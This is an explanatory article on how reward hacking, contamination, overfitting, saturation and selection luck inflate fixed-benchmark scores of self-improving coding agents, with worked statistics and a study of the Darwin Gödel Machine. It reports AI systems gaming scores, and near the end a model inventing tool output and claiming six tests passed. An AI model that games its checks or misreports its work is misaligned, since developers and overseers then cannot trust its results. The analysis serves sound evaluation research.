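# Reward hacking and benchmark saturation in fixed tests of improving AI agents

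## What is a static evaluator, and how does an agent improve against one?

Reward hacking and benchmark saturation are two ways a fixed test stops working as a measure of AI agents while developers use it to improve them. Reward hacking means reaching a high score without accomplishing the intended task. Saturation means that the best agents all score near the test's ceiling, so their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Both problems affect more than rankings, because developers also use scores to train agents, choose which version to keep and decide which to release, so a faulty score changes what they build.

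An *agent* is a language model together with the code that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The code turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and passes the results back to the model. The quality of this code strongly affects the agent's performance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early, simple version of the code and 28.3% with a better one.

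A *benchmark* is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare agents or to steer their improvement. The *harness* is the software that runs an agent on those tasks and computes the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this evaluation harness from the agent's own code, which many developers call an agent harness or a scaffold. Faults in the test setup affect the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after a researcher fixed the bugs and gave it a less restrictive scaffold.

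A *static evaluator* is a benchmark whose tasks and scoring rule stay the same while the agent improves. Developers want one because if this month's agent scores higher than last month's, the difference must come from the agent or from luck.

### One task from SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a convenient example because a program that anyone can read grades the answers. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an *issue* (a user's bug report or feature request), and it changed the project's test files. At least one test also had to fail before the change and pass after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

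One of these tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for software. The issue is a report that a Sphinx extension does not properly format the heading "Other Parameters" when a certain setting is on. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human developers fixed the problem. It has to produce a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. It does not see the tests that will be used to check the patch.

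The harness then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests, call them $F$, fail on the old code and pass once somebody has fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, $P$, pass both before and after the human fix, and they serve to show that the patch has not broken something else. For a patch $p$,

$$\text{resolved}(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every test in } F\cup P \text{ passes once the harness has applied } p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

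An agent's score on the benchmark is the percentage of tasks it resolves. There is no partial credit.

Jimenez and colleagues describe an attempt at the Sphinx task by SWE-Llama, a model they trained. It edited the right function but wrote it as though the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. The patch failed a test that checks the documentation that Sphinx produces when the setting is off, so the attempt correctly scored zero. If nobody in the Sphinx project had written a test for that case, the same faulty patch could have counted as a success.

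SWE-Llama wrote its patch in one pass, given the issue and the files that the human fix had changed. Agents now search the project themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs in which the model gets the issue, the repository, a set of tools, a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and an instruction not to modify the tests. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The first agent built for these tasks reached 12.47%, according to SWE-bench's own site. The leading models have since passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of the tasks.

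The designers wanted to know, roughly, whether a model can repair real software from a description of what is wrong. That skill is the *intended capability*. The percentage of tasks on which all the tests pass is the *proxy score*, which stands in for the skill and which developers try to raise. Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests could not guarantee reliable performance, since models' code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code.

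### How a score steers an agent

Reinforcement learning uses the score most directly. The agent makes several attempts at a task, the harness scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the all-or-nothing rule above as its reward, and *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls that rule a standard recipe for training software agents. This training can run at a large scale. Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model, was trained across 20,000 environments in parallel, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

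During training, the harness passes very little information to the model. A *trajectory*, the full record of what an agent wrote and did during one task, can include a long series of searches, edits and checks, but the test result compresses all of it into a single success or failure, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. The algorithm cannot tell why an attempt passed, so it strengthens the habits that led to the pass, whether they produced a sound repair or a trick.

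Automated search changes the code around a model and leaves the model itself unchanged. A program keeps an archive of agent versions, has an agent edit the code of one version to make a new one, runs the new version on benchmark tasks, and uses the record of passes and failures to choose which versions to develop further. Agents that change in this way are called *self-improving agents*, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is an early example. This kind of search can produce real gains. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) ran such a search against a fixed evaluator on software tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, and then tested the winning version on a *held-out set* of tasks that the search had never seen. The model passed 68.8% of these tasks in a standard scaffold and 75.0% in the code the search had found. The search kept running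 after that but found nothing better.

Developers run a slower version of the same loop when they change a prompt, add a tool or swap in a new model, rerun the benchmark, and keep the change if the score rises. Anthropic calls this hill-climbing and recommends it, because a team without such tests can only wait for users to complain. SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A company can optimise for a benchmark without ever training on its tasks, by releasing whichever candidate scores best.

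Improving an agent against a static evaluator assumes that if agent A outscores agent B, A is also better at what the designers meant to measure. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) states this assumption confidently, saying that rewarding success on the task "aligns the agent's learning objective with the ultimate goal" of software engineering. The assumption is often right, or close enough, and the roughly six points that Iacob and colleagues' fixed-evaluator search gained on unseen tasks are evidence for it. But it is an empirical claim about a particular test and set of agents, and it can fail in several different ways.

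### Four ways the assumption fails

**Reward hacking** occurs when an agent raises its score without doing the task. *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms* retells a case from early work on evolving programs, in which researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched a target stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but all of them were plainly broken, and one had deleted the target files.

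The best-known early cases come from games and robotics. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It averaged 20% more points than human players without finishing the race. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that points would reflect racing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its claw between the object and the camera, so that the human judges thought they saw a grasp. *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), collected about 60 such examples, and many researchers still use "specification gaming" to mean reward hacking.

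**Contamination.** A benchmark's tasks or answers can end up in a model's training data, and SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects that many model developers use for training. One task is to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that allowed usernames to end in a line break. The human fix changes the end of one text pattern in two places. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the task's identifier but no description of the problem, the model reproduced the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. An agent built on that model could submit a patch that fixes the bug, but its pass would be almost no evidence of how it handles a bug whose fix hasn't been published.

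**Overfitting to chance features of the test.** Any finite set of tasks has regularities that its designers never intended, and an agent can come to rely on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Chance features can also distort comparisons between language models. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that habitually capped the number of rows its database queries returned. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness, and much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared after an engineer fixed the defect.

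If every agent in a comparison solves the Sphinx task, the result doesn't help anyone choose between them, even if the task is excellent and each patch is an honest repair. When this is true of most of a benchmark's tasks, the benchmark is **saturated**, and large gains in ability produce small gains in score, or none. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests were short coding problems that a model answers in one attempt, but the new model's gains were on longer and more complex work. Qodo had to build different tests to measure those gains.

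The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) counts as reward hacking a case in which models meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients, which is much like the coin example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark overfitting as a form of reward hacking. The distinction is still useful because an inspector who checks the task after a reward hack will find it not done, with the race unfinished or the program broken. After contamination or overfitting, the task may well be done, and the problem appears only on new tasks, where the model has no answer to remember or the coin is somewhere else.

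Reward hacking, contamination and overfitting all inflate the score above what the agent's capability warrants. A loop guided by an inflated score keeps changing the agent in a direction nobody chose, while appearing to make progress. Saturation makes the score less informative, though the score can still be perfectly accurate. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm that compares attempts with one another learns nothing from a task that every attempt passes. In a search over agent versions, the remaining differences between the leaders are mostly noise, so the search starts to select for luck. An agent may turn out better than its test can register, but the loop has no way to prefer that version, so any further improvement of that kind is accidental. Alex Iacob's claim in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, that the quality of the test sets a limit a self-improving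 agent can never pass, is therefore too strong if taken literally.

Saturation can also be a sign of success, as when a team sets out to build an agent that fixes a certain class of bugs and the agent then fixes all of them. Anthropic advises teams to keep such tests and run them after every change to detect lost abilities, since a fall from 100% is informative even when a rise is impossible. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, agree that a saturated benchmark can mean a solved task, but only if the benchmark was valid in the first place. Exploits and remembered answers can also saturate a benchmark, and the top scores would look the same as those for a solved task.

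## Why can a score rise when the capability does not?

### Luck

Suppose a developer has 80 versions of an agent, all exactly as good as one another, and each would solve 40% of all the tasks that could have gone into the benchmark. The harness runs each version on 60 tasks. Some versions will do better than others by chance, so the scores scatter around 0.40 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{60}}\approx 0.063.$$

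A typical version scores between 0.34 and 0.46, but the developer keeps the best of the 80. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is $0.40 + 2.43\times 0.063\approx 0.55$. Choosing the top scorer therefore adds about 15 percentage points to the score, but that version will still solve 40% of new tasks, the same as the other 79.

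For $k$ equally good versions with true pass rate $p$, each scored on $N$ tasks, the expected excess is

$$\kappa_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. With $p=0.40$ this gives, in percentage points:

| Versions compared | $\kappa_k$ | 60 tasks | 240 tasks | 960 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
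| 80 | 2.43 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 20.5 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the excess, while testing more versions slowly increases it. With 80 versions, getting it below one point would take about 14,000 tasks, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

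In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on real leaderboards by redrawing the tasks thousands of times and reranking the models each time. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, or 78.3% after correction. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

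These corrections are smaller than the table might suggest. Xu and colleagues place 13 models in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, and 13 independent, equally good agents would give an excess of about three points. The corrections are smaller partly because real agents attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises every score without affecting which agent wins. The 15 points in the worked example are therefore close to a worst case.

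Real candidates also differ in ability, so choosing the top scorer selects partly for ability. Suppose the 80 true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. On average, the winner will score about 20 points above the group's mean, but its true pass rate will be about 7.5 points above the mean. Ability and luck contribute to the winner's lead in proportion to their variances, so about 38% of the lead comes from ability and 62% from luck.

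In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the gap between a small self-improving system's score and its accuracy on unseen questions. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and the loop kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. They also checked the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop reused the same 16 questions, its final score exceeded its accuracy on the unseen questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

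A loop like this can even make the agent worse. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in these experiments were improvements. If every proposed change is slightly harmful and the loop draws fresh questions each round, it will still occasionally accept one that scores well by luck. The log records each accepted change as a gain, while the agent gets steadily worse. Hu and Tang prove this for an idealised loop. They saw such a decline in exploratory runs but not in their larger preregistered study. One possible reason is that a loop that reuses its questions also keeps the current version's lucky score as the score to beat, which makes it less likely to accept harmful changes.

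### Goodhart's law

This family of problems is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

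Selection on luck is *regressional* Goodhart. The measure equals the goal plus some error, so picking a high measure also picks a high error. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to correct, because a statistician who knows the size of the error can discount for it. More simply, the developer with 80 versions can run the top-scoring version on new tasks.

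The other three variants are harder to correct for. In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal only within the ordinary range, and optimisation pushes the agent outside it. In *causal* Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody deliberately games the measure. Exploits can involve any of the three.

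### Exploits

Let $c$ be the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent truly solves, and $h$ the share of the remaining tasks that it passes by means of an exploit. Its expected score is

$$S = c + (1-c)h.$$

An agent that solves half of the tasks ($c=0.5$) and uses no exploits scores 0.5. If a new version solves the same half and passes 60% of the rest by an exploit ($h=0.6$), it scores $S = 0.5 + 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.8$. The score has risen by 30 percentage points, but the agent is no better at the work. The score can rise even if the agent gets worse. A version with $c=0.4$ and $h=0.6$ scores 0.76, which is 26 points above the original agent, so a loop that compared their scores would select the worse agent.

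An optimiser that maximises only $S$ will raise whichever of $c$ and $h$ adds more to the score for the same effort. A small increase in $c$ adds $1-h$ times as much to the score, and a small increase in $h$ adds $1-c$ times as much. At the start, with $c=0.5$ and $h=0$, a point of real ability adds a full point to the score and a point of exploitation adds half a point. The optimiser will therefore favour exploitation only if a point of it takes less than half the effort of a point of real ability.

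Exploiting a flaw in the harness is often easier than solving more tasks. The tasks an agent hasn't yet solved are the ones it finds hard, and each may need a different skill, whereas a single flaw may let it pass all of them. Once $h$ has reached 0.6, a point of real ability adds only 0.4 points to the score, while a point of exploitation still adds 0.5. Every successful exploit therefore weakens the incentive to solve tasks properly, and if $h$ reaches 1, further ability adds nothing to the score.

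The incentive to cheat also depends on how capable the agent already is. At $c=0.95$, an agent has little to gain from cheating, because even a perfect exploit can add only five points. It may still cheat when that takes less effort than solving the task. Suppose an exploit works on 60% of all tasks, and an agent that can solve half of all tasks uses the exploit wherever it works. If the tasks it can exploit are unrelated to the tasks it can solve, it now solves only 20% of the tasks honestly. Its score is again 0.8, so the score does not distinguish it from the agent that solves half honestly.

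Wang and colleagues argue more generally that when honest work and a shortcut can get the same high score, optimisation moves towards whichever takes less computation.

Adding more tasks of the same kind does not fix this. It shrinks the standard error around $S$ from about 5 points with 60 tasks to about half a point with 6,000, but $S$ itself stays at 0.8. Running the winner on unseen tasks would have exposed the lucky agent, but it fails here too if the same harness does the grading. The developer needs a different kind of check, such as a grader without the flaw or a person who reads the patch.

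Testing more candidates also makes exploits more likely to turn up. If one new version in a hundred happens to contain an exploit, a search over 80 versions has a 55% chance of including at least one, and a search over 400 has a 98% chance. *Decision System Engineering* makes the general point that when candidates differ in bias, both bias and noise help determine which one wins. A loop that builds new versions from its best scorers will also copy the exploit into later versions, so it no longer has to find the exploit by chance.

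The variant of Goodhart's law that applies depends on how the exploit arose. The story of the program that deleted its target files is an example of extremal Goodhart, because random changes led to a state where a perfect match no longer meant a correct program. The adversarial variant fits better when an agent works out how its grader operates and tries to fool it.

### Can a scoring rule be safe to optimise?

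*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when raising a proxy score is guaranteed not to reduce true performance, and shows that this guarantee is rarely available.

Their setting is reinforcement learning in an environment with finitely many states and actions. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that a policy can expect to collect. Two reward functions, with totals $J_1$ and $J_2$, are *hackable* relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

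$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ can raise the proxy $J_1$ while lowering the true goal $J_2$. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the other two more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. In that case, no plan with a higher proxy reward leaves fewer rooms clean.

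The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

The theorem generalises this to the set of all policies, including random ones. Two reward functions are then unhackable only in trivial cases, when one of them gives every policy the same total or both rank all policies in the same order. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so $J_1$ and $J_2$ are both linear functions of those frequencies. Starting from a policy that gives every action some probability, one can shift the frequencies slightly in any feasible direction. Unless the two functions increase in exactly the same direction, or one is constant,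 some shift raises one and lowers the other.

The result applies to any set of policies that contains even a small region of this kind. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore does not avoid the result.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward function and almost any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected a small gap in this result by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. A developer who chooses among 80 finished agents is choosing from a finite set, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to that choice.

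The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the benchmark in use may not be one. For example, the honest agent with $c=0.5$ and the exploiting agent with $c=0.4$ and $h=0.6$ form a finite set on which the score and the capability are a hackable pair. Each new version that a search produces can add another such pair of agents. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts probabilities by small amounts, is closer to the case that the impossibility theorem covers.

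The theorem is also less pessimistic than it may seem, because a pair counts as hackable if optimisation *could* go wrong. The definition includes disagreements between policies that no training run would reach, and it treats a trivial loss the same as a disaster. It also includes behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true value, which are mostly harmless. Skalse and colleagues note, for example, that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage a given amount of optimisation does.

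### The rise and fall of the true score

The classic measurements come from chatbots. To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers first train a *reward model*, a language model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot against its predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far this optimisation can go before the answers get worse. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

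They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To express how far optimisation had moved the chatbot from its starting point, they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$. The proxy score kept climbing as $d$ grew, but the gold score rose and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

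$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gains by twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

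Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped. A larger chatbot started out better but peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause the downturn, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true score on average, though the gain would be smaller than the proxy score suggests. The downturn must come from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

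El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is merely useless, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. An exploit that passes a whole benchmark creates a very large gap, and when such gaps are not very rare, the top scores come mainly from them.

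Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the proxy's training data limits the gain. If $M$ is the number of human comparisons, they derive that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

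$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; d^2\}}.$$

The improvement first increases with $d$, then reaches a ceiling set by the amount of data. This ceiling grows very slowly, as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters agree well with this form. For the smallest proxy model, the results could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but they clearly ruled out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

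These curves describe learned reward models, and nobody should expect $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to apply to a software test. An agent either finds a flaw in a harness or doesn't, so the flaw doesn't distort the score gradually. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for models that can. But the finding that early gains were real does apply, so a developer who finds good agreement between the proxy and the true goal at the start has learned little about how they will relate after heavy optimisation.

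### Asking the same test too many times

A benchmark can also lose its value through honest use, because every score reveals a little about its tasks. Developers usually guard against this with a held-out set, but that works only as long as the agent's design doesn't depend on it. Once a developer checks the held-out score, changes something and checks again, the set has begun to influence the design.

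Using the same held-out data to build and test a classifier can raise its score even when the data contains nothing to learn. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. An imaginary analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the held-out set. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on that set but only 50% on fresh data, because the labels were random.

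Their remedy, a *reusable holdout* called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out set. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a certain classifier is, and Thresholdout compares the answers on the training set and the held-out set. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the held-out set can no longer be used. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of disagreements stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this budget as the method's main limit.

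*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill, for public competitions in which contestants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores. The contestant submits many random answer sheets to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the sheets that score above one half, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. After $k$ submissions on $n$ questions, the final sheet beats chance by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, but it does not help answer any other questions.

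The *Ladder* leaderboard publishes a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A score can rise by that margin only a limited number of times, so the contestant receives little information however many entries they send. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test questions, the worst-case error grows as $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack by 10, and the Ladder's bound by about 1.26. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The protection weakens if one contestant opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

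The danger was smaller on real data. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on the competition site Kaggle and found little overfitting under the ordinary leaderboard, which fits with later replications of old test sets. Their explanation is that people who use a test only to check whether a submission is clearly better than their previous best are unknowingly running something like the Ladder.

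A self-improving agent's loop can run the test thousands of times, and it typically uses the results of individual tasks, which reveal far more than one overall score. When the test is small, the score can rise without a gain in capability even if the loop accepts only changes that raise it, as Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions showed.

Both methods guarantee only that the reported score will be close to the score the agent would get on new tasks under the same rules. The agent that solves half its tasks and reaches 80% with an exploit would still score 80% under either method, because the exploit works equally well on tasks the loop has not used.

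## What have self-improving coding agents done to the tests that select them?

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions and their benchmark scores. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues used benchmark scores instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They assumed that an agent with a higher score is a better programmer and therefore better at reprogramming itself.

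The search started with one simple agent, a language model with two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other viewed files and edited them only by overwriting the whole file. The model never changed. The search could rewrite the tools, the prompts and the order of work, but not the program that chose parents and kept the archive.

Each iteration began by picking a parent from the archive. If $\alpha$ is an agent's score, between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code, its chance of selection was proportional to

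$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. Once an agent that solves half its tasks has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05. Weak agents keep a small chance of being selected because a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents.

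Another model, OpenAI's o1, then read the log of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement, written up like a GitHub issue. The parent made that change to its own code, which produced a new agent. About half of the new agents could still edit code, and only those entered the archive.

The harness scored agents in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks to check that it still worked, and those that passed attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted another 140, for a total of 200. A run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

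The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. The final SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best. It checked for patches that were empty or changed only test files. OpenHands, a human-built agent that used the same model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

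### How much of the gain was real?

Luck explains only a small part of the SWE-bench gain. If none of the 80 new versions were better than the first agent, the formula for selection noise would give an expected best score of about 27% on 200 tasks, 7 points above the true rate. Luck would add slightly more if the versions had all improved to the same true rate. At a true rate of 41.5%, the expected best score would be about 50%, so the real gain would still be more than 20 points.

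Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the rise. Many of these tasks were probably in the model's training data, but the first and last agents used the same model, so both could draw on the same memorised answers. A bigger worry is that the 200 tasks came from only three of SWE-bench's twelve projects, with 153 from Django and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy, an astronomy toolkit. An agent could have become better at Django in particular.

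Zhang and colleagues checked for this by testing each agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% of the agent evolved there. This is strong evidence that its improvements were general. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20.0%. That is a difference of nine tasks out of 200, which could easily be luck.

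The Polyglot gain was also smaller on the full benchmark. During the search, the harness scored agents on a small subset of the tasks, where the best one reached 38.0%. That agent scored 30.7% on the full set, which cut the 24-point gain by about 7 points. Such a drop is expected after choosing the top scorer on a small test.

Changing the underlying model gives the same contrast between the two agents:

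| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
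| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements carry over to other models. The evidence is convincing for the SWE-bench agent, but the Polyglot agent gains only about one point with either Claude model, so most of its improvements seem to address weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

The design also let the o1 model that proposed improvements see the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so a proposal could have carried an answer into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and modifications and found no sign of this, and the results on Polyglot make it unlikely that leaked answers produced much of the SWE-bench gain.

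Not all of the real gain came from self-improvement. In a control run, the original agent made all the edits, so the editor never got better. That search still reached 39.0%, a gain of 19 of the 30 points. Another control, which kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, reached only 23.0%.

### The agent that removed the markers

The search raised its scores largely by improving the agents in the main runs, but not in a side experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe in an appendix.

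They had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes pretended to use its tools when its context, the text it had to read, became very long. It would write out a command and the command's output as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it invented a run of six tests on a Django feature, reported that all six had passed in 0.001 seconds, and explained that such speed was to be expected. These inventions did further damage, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains, because the false log became part of the text that the agent read next. The agent then went on as if its changes had passed the tests. (Sakana AI is a Tokyo company, and several of its researchers worked on the project.)

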